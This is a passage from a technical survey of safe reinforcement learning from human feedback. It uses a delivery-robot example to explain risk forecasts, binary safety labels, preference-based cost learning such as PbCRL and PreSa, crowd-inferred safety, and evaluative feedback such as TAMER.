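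The recursion assumes that each label describes the present moment, but people's risk scores are often already forecasts. Suppose the adviser gives both the junction and the wet patch 0.4, meaning the same possible fall each time. If the designers enter her scores as $c$, without discounting, the wet patch comes out at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the junction at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.78. The 40% risk has nearly doubled because the same fall is counted three times, once in each score and once when it happens. It would be better to use her scores as estimates of $Q_{\text{risk}}$ and to keep $c$ for labels such as "it has fallen".

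### What the agent does with the forecast

The mildest way to use a risk forecast is to reduce the agent's reward for risky actions. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, replace each reward $r_t$ with $r_t - \lambda p_t$, where $p_t$ is the predicted probability that the current action leads to an unsafe state. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how many points of reward the agent loses per unit of risk.

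They get $p_t$ from a classifier instead of the recursion. Nobody can label an action as one that never leads to harm, so the classifier learns to tell actions taken on trips that ended badly from actions taken on any trip. Say the robot took the short route on 50 of its 100 trips and fell on 10 of those 50. Turning onto the short route then appears 10 times among the bad trips and 50 times among all trips, so the classifier's output $F$ should be 10/60. The formula $p = F/(1-F)$ converts this to 10/50, which is the correct risk of 0.2.

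The penalty applies at every step, so its total depends on how long the risk lasts. If the forecast is 0.4 on each of the first two steps of the short route and 0 after the water, the penalties add up to $0.8\lambda$. The long route scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 5. If $\lambda$ is set to 20, the number of points a slip actually loses, the total penalty is 16 points for an expected loss of 8. Zhang and Guo derive a minimum for $\lambda$ that should make any unsafe trip score worse than any safe one of the same length. They assume that predicted risk rises in a straight line towards the accident, but on the wet corridor it stays at 0.4 and then jumps to 1.

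The penalty only discourages risk, but the method also ends a training episode as soon as the predicted risk passes a threshold, set at 0.9 in the experiments. On four simulated robots, with three runs each, the method did slightly worse on two and better on two than a rival that learns a model of its environment. It greatly outperformed two other methods that don't learn such a model.

In Zhang and Guo's *Safety Modulation* (2025), the critic predicts the total cost still to come instead of a probability, so a forecast of 3 is meaningful and stands for three expected violations (after discounting). The method adds this forecast to the cost so far and multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the total $C$:

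$$f = \frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\,\bigl[1 - b^{\,C-d}\bigr]$$

where $d$ is the permitted cost and $b$ sets how sharply the weight falls. Zhang and Guo used $d = 25$ and $b = 3$. The weight is 1 when the total is 0, still 0.67 at a total of 24, zero at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. The agent therefore hardly notices the limit until it is about to cross it. This is advisory too, though the price rises very steeply.

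Multiplication only works as intended when rewards are positive. The delivery robot earns −1 per step. Once it is over the limit, multiplying that by −2 gives +2, so it would gain points by taking extra steps. Its designers could add a constant to make every step's reward positive, but that would favour the longer route.

In six simulated navigation tasks, Safety Modulation kept violations close to the limit of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps, and it earned more reward than the two other methods that roughly kept to that limit. However, it was allowed twice as many violations at the start of training. That many violations might be acceptable if they only scuffed paintwork, but not if they caused injuries.

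Recovery RL goes further by overriding the agent's risky choices. One policy pursues the task, but whenever the risk of its proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk acts instead. With a threshold of 0.2 and no discounting, the robot could propose the short route on a wet day but not take it. The method of Srinivasan and colleagues is similarly strict, because it gives actions above the threshold zero probability. Recovery RL relies on a learned estimate of risk, so it fails wherever the estimate is too low or the recovery policy cannot return the agent to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. They saw this as encouraging, since the same trigger could call a human supervisor.

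The critic also needs examples of failure before training starts. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them with simple hand-designed policies, such as one that steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task of pulling one block out from among others, they normally used 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good results. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as earlier methods across six simulated tasks, and about 3 times as many on a real surgical robot avoiding obstacles. This ratio is almost the same for 100 successes with 10 violations as for 1,000 with 100, so it can't be used to judge whether either record would be acceptable.

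### Learning from "safe" and "unsafe"

Asking people to label cases "safe" or "unsafe" avoids the problem of what a number means, although the adviser still has to decide where the line between them falls. These labels also give the agent less information than numerical scores. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) point out in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* that scores can show a trend towards danger, so the agent can estimate where the boundary lies. With only binary labels, the agent is left uncertain about everything between the cases labelled safe and those labelled unsafe.

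Their method, SABRE, keeps a list of every candidate safety rule that fits all the labels so far. Say the robot can now see puddles, and the candidates all have the form "a puddle is safe to cross if it is narrower than some width". The adviser has called a 20 cm puddle safe and an 80 cm one unsafe. Every surviving rule permits puddles up to 20 cm and forbids those of 80 cm or more, but the rules disagree about the rest. The robot then proceeds as follows:

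1. It considers only behaviour that every surviving rule permits, plus one policy that it knows to be safe, such as standing still.
2. Within those limits, it heads for situations on which the rules disagree. It can approach a 50 cm puddle without crossing it.
3. After the episode, it asks the adviser about the uncertain cases it saw. If she calls the 50 cm puddle safe, the disagreement shrinks to widths between 50 and 80 cm.
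4. It repeats this, periodically adding newly approved behaviour to what it may do, and finally learns the delivery task within the limits that remain.

Because the questions come between episodes, nobody has to watch the agent's every move. Bennett and colleagues prove that the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training, and that with high probability it ends up close to the best safe policy. As the designers demand a better final policy, the number of labels grows much more slowly than the number of episodes. In a small simulated test with five steps per episode, SABRE needed labels for about 0.2% of the state–action pairs it encountered and took no unsafe actions.

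The proof requires every label to be correct, the true rule to be among the candidates, and the agent to know a policy that is safe everywhere. The claim about the quality of the final policy also requires limits on how complicated the task and the rules can be, and a learning algorithm that reliably finds near-optimal behaviour.

One wrong label can break the safety guarantee. Suppose the robot can safely cross puddles up to 60 cm wide, but the adviser mistakenly calls a 70 cm puddle safe. The robot discards every rule with a limit below 70 cm, including the true one. It will then cross a 65 cm puddle without asking, because all the remaining rules classify it as safe. If she instead calls a 30 cm puddle unsafe, the robot only loses reward, by going around puddles it could have crossed. Even correct labels can cause the same errors if the true boundary depends on the type of floor and none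 of the candidate rules include it.

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object to the assumption that a safe action always exists. For example, even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action when travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall. Their method, LoBiSaRL, therefore requires that, with high probability, every action from the current step until the end of the episode be safe.

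LoBiSaRL models the probability of a "safe" label as $\mu(\phi(s,a)\cdot w)$. The features $\phi$ describe the situation and action, the agent learns the weights $w$ from the labels, and $\mu$ turns the score $\phi(s,a)\cdot w$ into a probability. The agent takes a low estimate of the score and subtracts a margin for how much the situation could deteriorate before the episode ends. The margin grows with the number of steps left and with how far the agent departs from a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed. Suppose the designers require a probability of 99%, which corresponds to a score of 4.6 on the usual logistic curve. If the low estimate is 6 and the margin is 0.2 per remaining step, then with ten steps left the agent has 6 − 2 = 4 and must refuse the action, but with five left it has 6 − 1 = 5 and may take it.

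This guarantee assumes that the features are right, that safety changes gradually between similar situations, and that the conservative policy limits how fast the situation can change. Wachi and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly generated grids whose safety rules were designed to fit the model. LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An agent that checked only the current step earned 86% but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average.

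LoBiSaRL tolerates noise in the labels if the errors average out to zero, but human errors may not. When an action is always safe, a mistaken label can only make it look less safe. An adviser who gets one label in ten wrong at random would make the action look 90% safe, and a robot that requires 99% would never take it. Random errors like these mostly make the robot avoid safe actions. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the adviser always mislabels 65 cm puddles as safe, more labels only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong label.

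### Scores from people instead of simulators

In most of the experiments above, the software running the task supplied the costs and labels. A simulator reports every fall immediately and applies the same definition each time, and its labels don't get worse over a long session as a bored person's might. The results are therefore good evidence of what an agent can do with correct costs, but they only weakly indicate how it would perform with an adviser's ratings.

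People can agree when they judge risk. For RAID, the driving dataset in *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026), two experienced drivers watched traffic videos and marked what would make them stop or change course. Their intra-class correlation, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when raters match perfectly, was 0.87. However, they were judging a fairly concrete question, and their agreement doesn't show that their judgments were correct.

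A robot that treats risk scores as probabilities needs them to be calibrated, meaning that harm follows about 30% of the situations rated 0.3. Evidence that people's risk ratings are calibrated is hard to find, partly because serious accidents are rare. Among 100 situations rated at 1%, we would expect one accident if the ratings were right and two if the true risk were double, a difference far too small to detect.

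Near misses are more common than accidents, but researchers have to decide what counts as a near miss. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an automatic risk score for driving partly on collisions and partly on hard braking and swerving. When they retrained it without the separate training on when such events happen, it got slightly better at identifying collisions, but its correlation with the severity of evasive manoeuvres on collision-free drives fell from 0.28 to 0.08. They acknowledge that fine-grained risk has no unique ground truth. An adviser's ratings could therefore look well calibrated against one standard and poorly calibrated against another.

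People also tend to give rare disasters more weight than their probability warrants. Suppose the adviser reacts to a 10% chance of a slip as if it were 25%. The short route then seems worth 1 point to her, so she recommends the long one. A robot that knows the chance is 10%, and assumes she treats it as 10%, would conclude that a slip loses more than 40 points. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied this mistake in robots that move among people and learn from their preferences. In preliminary experiments with risk-sensitive users, allowing for the overweighting helped robots learn reward functions that led to substantially better choices. It is less clear that a robot should always correct for it, since an adviser who overweights a rare disaster may want more caution than the expected harm justifies.

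## Preferences between behaviours as evidence about safety

An adviser who can't decide whether the short route deserves a 3 or a 6 for danger can usually say which of two recorded trips was safer, because a comparison doesn't require agreeing on what each number means. But her choice only ranks the two trips, and a limit on average harm also depends on how much more harmful one was than the other.

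### From choices to numbers

To learn from comparisons, the agent needs an assumption that links choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Applied to behaviour, it gives each recorded clip $i$ a total reward $R_i$ and assumes that the adviser prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

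The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% for a difference of 0, 73% for a difference of 1 and 98% for a difference of 4.

The learner adjusts its reward function to make the adviser's actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, this loss is $-\ln$ of the probability that the function gave to her choice. Suppose the delivery robot shows her a trip along the wet short route, on which it happened not to slip, and a trip along the long route. Its reward function gives them 6 and 2, so it predicts that she will choose the short trip with probability 0.98. The loss is about 0.02 if she does and about 4 if she chooses the long trip.

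Suppose the learner can change only the penalty $w$ for stepping on wet floor, and the adviser chooses the long trip over the short one in eight of ten comparisons. The best fit gives the long trip a probability of 0.8, which requires it to score $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ points more than the short one. The short trip's score, $6 - w$, must therefore equal $2 - 1.39$, so the penalty is about 5.4.

If she chooses the long trip all ten times, no finite penalty fits best, because raising the penalty always lowers the loss a little further. The final penalty then depends on when training stops and how strongly the designers discourage large values. The model infers how much better one option is than another from how often she contradicts herself, so if she is perfectly consistent, it can learn only how she ranks them. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, acknowledges that the formula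 assumes a teacher whose choices vary in a particular way, and that real people's biases could lead to poor inferences.

### Bringing comparisons to deep reinforcement learning

Researchers had been training agents on rankings for several years when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy and the reward function. The system runs three processes at once: the agent acts and improves its policy using the predicted reward, a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, and the reward network trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

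The clips lasted one or two seconds. Contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task. That was enough for the agent to learn most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games without seeing their rewards, although people had judged less than 1% of its behaviour. About an hour of comparisons was also enough to train an agent to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward function.

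Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, the probability that someone prefers a clip scoring 10 points lower is about 0.00005, so choosing that clip by mistake would produce a loss of 10. With it, the probability never falls below 0.05 and the loss never exceeds 3.

They also ran versions in which a program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Using a program is cheap and repeatable, and most of the safety research below relies on it.

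Researchers have also generated comparisons without asking people to make them. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes an extension in which Ibarz and colleagues treat every human demonstration as better than anything the agent does. Later methods build comparisons from an adviser's interventions.

Comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the overall level of the reward. If the learned reward for every step is 2 points too high, both clips' totals rise by the same amount and the predicted preferences stay the same. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to average zero. The delivery robot's routes differ in length, so adding 2 points per step raises the short route's value from 6 to 14 and the long route's from 2 to 18. The long route then scores higher, even though nobody has expressed a preference for it.

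### Total reward or regret

The formula uses a total for each clip, but people may not judge a clip by the reward collected in it. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people judge a clip by regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Lin and Brown (2026) describe both models in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. The regret model replaces each reward with the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$, the action's advantage under the best policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

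The two models can disagree sharply about short clips. For example, one single-step clip might show the robot turning onto the short route on a wet day, and another might show it turning onto the long one. The robot loses 1 point for each step, so the total-reward model predicts an even split. With the damage from slips included, the short route is worth −2 and the long one 2. The advantages are therefore −4 and 0, and the regret model predicts that the adviser will choose the long route 98% of the time. The regret model seems much more plausible, since anyone who knows the floor is wet can see that turning onto the short route is a mistake, even though the clip ends before anything has happened.

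If the designers assume total reward but the adviser judges by regret, the function they learn approximates the advantage. Lin and Brown note, citing later work by Knox and colleagues among others, that an agent maximising this function still learns the same best policy. Problems arise when somebody uses the function for anything else. Suppose the warehouse lays a mat that cuts the chance of a slip from 40% to 5%. The short route is now worth $6 - 1 = 5$, and a robot that had learned to subtract 20 points for a slip could work out that it should take it. A robot that had learned the advantage would still subtract 4 points for the turn itself and keep to the long route.

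An advantage is also useless for checking whether a policy stays within a limit on harm, because a policy that always takes the best action has a total advantage of zero, however much unavoidable harm it causes. For example, if both routes were wet, the less dangerous one would still score zero.

Contrastive Preference Learning (Hejna et al., 2024) uses the regret model to train a policy directly from comparisons, without a reward function. For an agent penalised for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the optimal advantage equals $\alpha \ln[\pi^*(a|s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)]$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy to the comparisons. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and the reference policy picks each route half the time, a policy that takes the long route 90% of the time implies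 a 90% chance that the adviser will prefer that turn in a comparison.

### Why a ranking does not fix an average

A constrained MDP limits expected cost, so the agent needs the size of each cost. Suppose three of the robot's trips are equally likely, the designers allow an average cost of up to 3, and the adviser calls a trip unsafe if it costs more than 3.

| Trip | True cost | Learned cost | Adviser's label |
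|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | safe |
| B | 2 | 2 | safe |
| C | 10 | 4 | unsafe |
| Mean | 4.33 | 2.33 | |

The learned costs put the trips in the correct order and on the correct sides of the threshold, so an adviser who always prefers the lower-cost trip and labels every trip correctly will never contradict them. Yet the robot calculates that its average cost is within the limit when the true average is well over it. Learned costs of 1, 2 and 1,000 would fit her answers equally well but would make the robot far too cautious.

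An adviser who erred exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would eventually reveal how much the trips' costs differ. She would choose trip C over trip B about 12% of the time if their costs differed by 2, but only about 3 times in 10,000 if they differed by 8. Relatively few comparisons would be enough to rule out a difference of 2. A difference of 6 would produce about 25 such choices in 10,000, so telling it from a difference of 8 could take thousands of comparisons. The model is therefore least informative about the size of the worst outcomes, which can dominate an average.

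Cost models used in practice usually add up a cost for each step, so comparisons between trips also give some evidence of how much worse one event is than another. If the adviser judges one fall worse than three scrapes but better than five, the cost of a fall must be between three and five times that of a scrape. This works only if the data include trips bad enough to compare with the worst ones, and such trips are often rare.

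The adviser's safe/unsafe labels determine the share of unsafe trips, which is one in three under both columns of costs, so they are enough to enforce a limit on that share. Enforcing a limit on average damage also requires some measurements of damage, such as the repair bill for trip C.

### Preference-based Constrained RL

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) tried to correct the underestimate without measuring any costs. They argue that true costs are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few trips have far higher costs than the rest, because one accident tends to lead to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to be near more. They say that plain Bradley-Terry models tend to learn a more symmetric distribution of costs and so underestimate the mean.

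Their method, Preference-based Constrained RL (PbCRL), learns a cost $\hat C(\tau)$ for each trajectory $\tau$ from pairwise comparisons and safety labels. They treat a label as one more comparison, between the trajectory and an imaginary one that lies exactly on the safety threshold. The imaginary trajectory has a learned cost of 0, so

$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \sigma(-\hat C(\tau)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

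On this scale the learned costs of the three trips become −2, −1 and 1, and the true ones −2, −1 and 7.

A "dead zone" then pushes the costs of unsafe trajectories upwards. For these trajectories, the training loss uses $\sigma(\hat C(\tau) - \delta)$ instead of $\sigma(\hat C(\tau))$ as the probability of the label "unsafe", so the cost must be well above $\delta$, rather than well above 0, for the loss to be small. At trip C's learned cost of 1, the plain loss pushes the cost up with a strength of 0.27, compared with 0.5 when $\delta = 1$.

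Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and after any number of training steps, every unsafe trajectory has a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it. The distribution of learned costs therefore has a heavier right tail. The proof assumes that training can adjust each trajectory's cost independently, but updating a neural network changes the costs of many trajectories together.

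Even if we accept the theorem as stated, it doesn't guarantee a correct mean. Suppose the dead zone raises the learned cost of trip C from 1 to 2. The tail is heavier, but the learned mean is still −0.33 and the robot still treats its behaviour as compliant. If the dead zone raises the cost to 7, the mean is correct, and at 11 it is twice the true value. All three results satisfy the theorem. The label "unsafe" doesn't distinguish a trip with a cost of 4 from one with a cost of 10, so choosing the right size for $\delta$ requires other information.

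Li and colleagues' own tests show the same thing. They varied $\delta$ in two tasks in which a simulated robot moves among obstacles. The table gives the robot's true average cost after training and the distance between the learned and true cost distributions (roughly, how far the learned costs would have to shift to match the true ones).

| $\delta$ | Goal task: cost (limit 20) | Goal task: distance | Push task: cost (limit 35) | Push task: distance |
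|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 29.1 | 30.9 | 23.6 |

A small dead zone hardly helps, and a large one makes the robot more cautious than the limit requires, so it earns somewhat less reward. The best setting tested was 1, but researchers could see this only because the simulator reported the true costs.

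Training has two stages. In the first, the cost model learns from recorded trajectories with a fixed $\delta$. In the second, the agent trains its policy while new labels on its current behaviour refine the cost model and adjust $\delta$. The adjustment aims to match the predicted share of unsafe trajectories to the labelled share. This keeps the labels consistent as the agent changes, but it can't detect the error in the example, where both shares are one in three. The second stage still helped in practice. Without it, the robot's cost was 22.7 in the Goal task and 37.5 in the Push task, both over the limit.

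The loss also includes a signal-to-noise term that rewards the model for spreading out its cost estimates, because nearly equal costs would give the agent little to learn from. The term equals $-\zeta$ times the variance of the learned costs, divided by the entropy of the preference labels (a measure of how unpredictable they are). In the Goal task, it reduced the cost halfway through training from 24.8 to 18.4 and raised the final reward from 20.7 to 23.4. The final cost was almost the same with or without the term, so its benefit was faster learning and more reward. With ten times the weight, the final reward fell to 6.5.

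### How well the learned constraint worked

Li and colleagues compared four methods on six simulated robot tasks, three with speed limits and three with obstacles. PPO-Lag received the true costs, so it shows what an agent could achieve with a perfect cost function. PPO-BT learned costs with the plain Bradley-Terry model. RLSF, a 2024 method by Reddy Chirra and colleagues, learned whether each step was safe. The three methods that learned costs each had 20,000 labels, all from a program that read the true costs. These are the results for the obstacle tasks, with average cost followed by average reward:

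| Task (cost limit) | PPO-Lag | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
| Push (35) | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

PbCRL's average cost was below the limit in all six tasks, while PPO-BT's was below it in only one. When Li and colleagues set the limit at 20 for every task, PbCRL went slightly over in two tasks and PPO-BT went over in all six. In the Button task, PPO-BT's cost model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's (82% against 80%), yet its agent exceeded the limit by a quarter. Researchers who judge a cost model only by its accuracy could therefore approve one that leads to unsafe behaviour.

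RLSF made the opposite error and overestimated the cost. In the Goal task, its learned cost was about 90 when the true cost was 8. Li and colleagues attribute this to feedback on long stretches of behaviour, which RLSF handles poorly. A label on a whole trip doesn't identify the step that went wrong, and a learner that marks all four steps of the short route as unsafe because of one slip counts that slip four times. Their comparison is therefore a poor guide to how RLSF performs with feedback on shorter segments or single states.

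The results show that PbCRL can recover a workable constraint from correct labels, but the test conditions were favourable. The first stage used 18,000 of the 20,000 labels, and its trajectories came from a PPO-Lag agent, which designers couldn't train without a cost function. The program also made no labelling mistakes. When Li and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in the Goal task, PbCRL's learned costs stayed closer to the true distribution than PPO-BT's, but at 30% they were slightly further away.

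The heavy-tail explanation is also less well supported than the results. In a driving task with a blocked road, the two methods' learned distributions were almost equally far from the true one (5.9 and 6.0), yet only PPO-BT exceeded the limit.

### Asking about usefulness and safety separately

If the adviser prefers a fast trip over a wet floor to a slow trip over a dry one, she may not mind the water, or she may mind it but be in a hurry. Her answer alone doesn't show which. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024 for training language models, therefore asks about usefulness and harm separately. According to *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), people compare responses for each and also label every response safe or unsafe. The usefulness comparisons train a reward model, while the harm comparisons and the labels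 train a cost model. The system then maximises reward under a limit on cost.

Li and colleagues ran a preliminary test of PbCRL on a small language model, using human labels from the Safe RLHF dataset. Another language model judged the responses on harmlessness, and PbCRL won 82.1% of comparisons, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF. This is some evidence that the dead zone can help with human labels, but it doesn't show whether either system met a limit that people would recognise. Safe RLHF, which Li and colleagues adapted to robots as PPO-BT, learns costs with the plain Bradley-Terry formula, so it is open to the same error about averages.

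Gong and colleagues also object that errors in the learned rewards and costs build up over long tasks. Their method, PreSa, learns a policy directly from recorded behaviour. It uses labels for which of two clips does the task better and whether each clip is safe, but needs no comparisons of harm. The task comparisons train the policy through Contrastive Preference Learning. For safety, PreSa scores each clip by how much more probable its actions are under the new policy than under a reference policy. Safe clips should score above the average and unsafe ones below it. If a safe clip scores 2 above the average and an unsafe one 1 below, their labels have probabilities of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, with a mean of 0.81. Gong and colleagues required a mean of 0.9 or 0.95, so training would put more weight on safety until the policy agreed better with the labels.

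This constraint limits disagreement with the labels, which does not necessarily keep average cost within its limit. On 38 simulated tasks with 10,000 labelled pairs each, PreSa kept its average cost within the limit on 31, compared with 12 for a version of Safe RLHF adapted to control tasks, but PreSa usually earned less reward. On the largest group, 21 tasks from the SafetyGym suite, PreSa's average cost was 1.23 times the limit, mainly because of a few bad failures, including a running robot that incurred almost six times the permitted cost.

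A program labelled the clips in these tests. PreSa assumes that people judge by regret, but the program preferred the clip with the higher total reward, because computing optimal advantages would have meant solving every task first. Gong and colleagues argue that judging by reward and judging by regret lead to the same best policy when rewards are frequent. To decide whether a clip was safe, the program scaled the cost limit to the clip's length. If the limit is 20 for a trip of 1,000 steps, it is 2 for a clip of 100 steps, so a clip with three violations counts as unsafe even if the rest of the trip has none.

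Gong and colleagues also collected human labels for two simulated driving tasks. The labellers judged task completion, safety and overall quality in separate sessions, so that one answer would influence the others less. People then rated the trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They judged PreSa's driving safe in 87% of cases at an intersection and 83% in a U-turn. An agent trained only on the overall preferences scored 80% and 73%, and the adapted Safe RLHF scored 70% and 55%.

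Gong and colleagues take this as support for asking about safety separately. However, with about 30 trajectories per method in each task, PreSa's lead over the agent trained on overall preferences is two or three trajectories. PreSa also received more information, since it had a comparison and two safety labels for each pair of clips, while the other agent had only a comparison. A fairer test would use the same amount of labellers' time for both agents.

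### Inferring safety from a crowd

Sometimes the only data are overall preferences from people with different goals. Lin and Brown start from the idea that such people may still agree about safety. For example, some warehouse staff may want parcels at the north dock and others at the south dock, but nobody wants the robot to fall. Each person's reward has a private part for their goal and a shared part that subtracts a large penalty $K$ for anything unsafe.

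For trajectories of $L$ steps, Lin and Brown prove that if the penalty $K$ is more than $2L$ times the largest private reward for a single step, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. A single reward model trained on unlimited data will learn the same preference. With 8 steps and private rewards of at most 1 point per step, a penalty above 16 is enough, so the 20 points for a slip meet the condition. But if someone values an arrival at 10 points, the condition requires a penalty above 160. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it comes close to assuming that no goal is ever worth a risk. This assumption lets Lin and Brown avoid the problem with averages. If the agent must never do anything unsafe, it only has to rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour.

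The learned reward also reflects the majority's goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model ranks everything exactly as that group does. With five possible trips, any share above 80% is enough. If most of the staff want the north dock, a robot that adds the learned reward to a new task at the south dock will avoid wet floors but also tend to drift north.

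Their solution is to reuse behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network uses each person's comparisons to infer a hidden variable that represents what that person wants, and the agent learns a skill, a complete way of behaving, for each value of the variable. In a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each step to maximise only the new task's reward. Since every skill avoids what the whole crowd dislikes, combinations of skills should avoid it too.

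Lin and Brown prove this for skills that are each optimal. This condition is hard to meet, because switching between skills can take the robot to places where no single skill would have taken it. For example, a robot that alternates between passing a pillar on the left and passing it on the right may end up heading straight for it.

They tested two versions on six simulated tasks. The versions had 2% and 3% of the safety cost of an agent that pursued only the task reward, and earned 92% and 93% of the reward of an agent that knew the true safety rule. Adding the learned reward to the task reward with equal weights gave 5% of the cost and 82% of the reward. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, the new method's results hardly changed, but the results of adding the rewards got clearly worse.

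The same experiments included an agent that learned from comparisons about safety alone, as in Safe RLHF. It did better than either version, with 1% of the cost and 104% of the reward. Asking about safety separately therefore seems preferable where possible, and inference from mixed preferences is more useful for existing data.

A program, not a real crowd, generated every preference in these tests from reward functions that all contained the same safety penalty, so the agreement was built in. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preferences at random, safety got worse but the task reward barely changed. Designers who monitored only the task reward could easily miss the decline in safety.

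## What praise and criticism tell the agent

An adviser can compare recorded trips only after they end, but can say "good" or "bad" while watching the robot move. This takes little effort, though the agent must infer a lot from the feedback.

Suppose the delivery robot can now see a puddle ahead, and it can rush through, cross slowly or go around. After accounting for damage, the adviser values these options at 2, 6 and 8 points. The robot has always rushed through, but today it crosses slowly, and she says "good". Researchers have built agents that interpret this kind of praise in one of three ways.

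| Reading | What "good" means | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | the robot has earned a point | tries to collect as many points as it can over time |
| Label | crossing slowly is the right action here | crosses slowly from now on |
| Comment on improvement | crossing slowly beats what the robot usually does | makes crossing slowly more likely than it was |

Only the third reading is correct here, because going around would be better still. Bahrpeyma considers the main theoretical contribution of this line of research to be the recognition that human feedback is not an MDP reward. *Policy Shaping* uses the second reading in its Advise method, which treats feedback as direct labels on the policy.

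Turning words into numbers also causes problems. *Learning Something from Nothing* concludes that any choice of values for "ok" and "good", such as +1 and +3 or +1 and +17, is likely to be arbitrary. If silence counts as 0, the agent can't tell whether to repeat the action, because 0 is better than −1 but worse than the +1 it might have received.

### Praise that pays for going in circles

An agent that adds up praise may find a way to earn it without finishing the task. Researchers use the term "positive reward cycle" for a loop that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain.

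*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people create such loops. The researchers asked 39 people online to help train a school of 24 virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Each dog made one move, and together the moves covered every possible step on the grid. People rated each move on a scale from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" to "a few delicious treats", which the researchers coded as −1 to 1. They added the ratings along a six-step loop that follows the path part of the way and returns through the garden. The average total was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave the loop a positive total.

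Suppose the ratings give the dog 0.5 points for each of the four steps on the path and take away 0.5 for each of the two steps in the garden, so that every lap gains 1 point. Suppose also that the house is three praised steps from the place where the dog could turn into the garden. From that place, with a discount factor of 0.95, walking to the house is worth 1.4 and circling forever is worth 2.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the house is still worth 1.4, but circling is worth only 0.9. The loop is therefore a problem only for agents that give enough weight to later rewards, as most reinforcement learning agents do.

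The potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues can't create this problem, since without discounting they add up to zero around any loop. But people don't choose their praise so that it cancels out. Seventeen of the 39 people rated moves roughly as right or wrong. Another 17 tended to reward the dog for being on the path, even when it walked away from the house. Under that second pattern, an agent could keep collecting reward by pacing back and forth on the path. Only one person gave ratings that suited an agent that maximises reward.

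In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves followed a script in which it improved, mastered the task and then, on the last day, walked the loop. People still gave the loop an average of +0.67, and 24 of them gave it a positive total. Praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but never disappeared. Tapering praise in this way makes the loop less rewarding, but evidently not by enough to stop it from being rewarding on average.

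### TAMER

Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which they published in 2009, avoids the loops because the agent never adds up praise over time. It assumes that the trainer has a fixed function $H(s,a)$ in mind that says how much she approves of each action in each state. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* sets out, the agent learns an estimate $\hat H$ from her feedback by supervised learning and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval:

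$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, it can learn from feedback $f$ with the update

$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,f - \hat H(s,a)\,]$$

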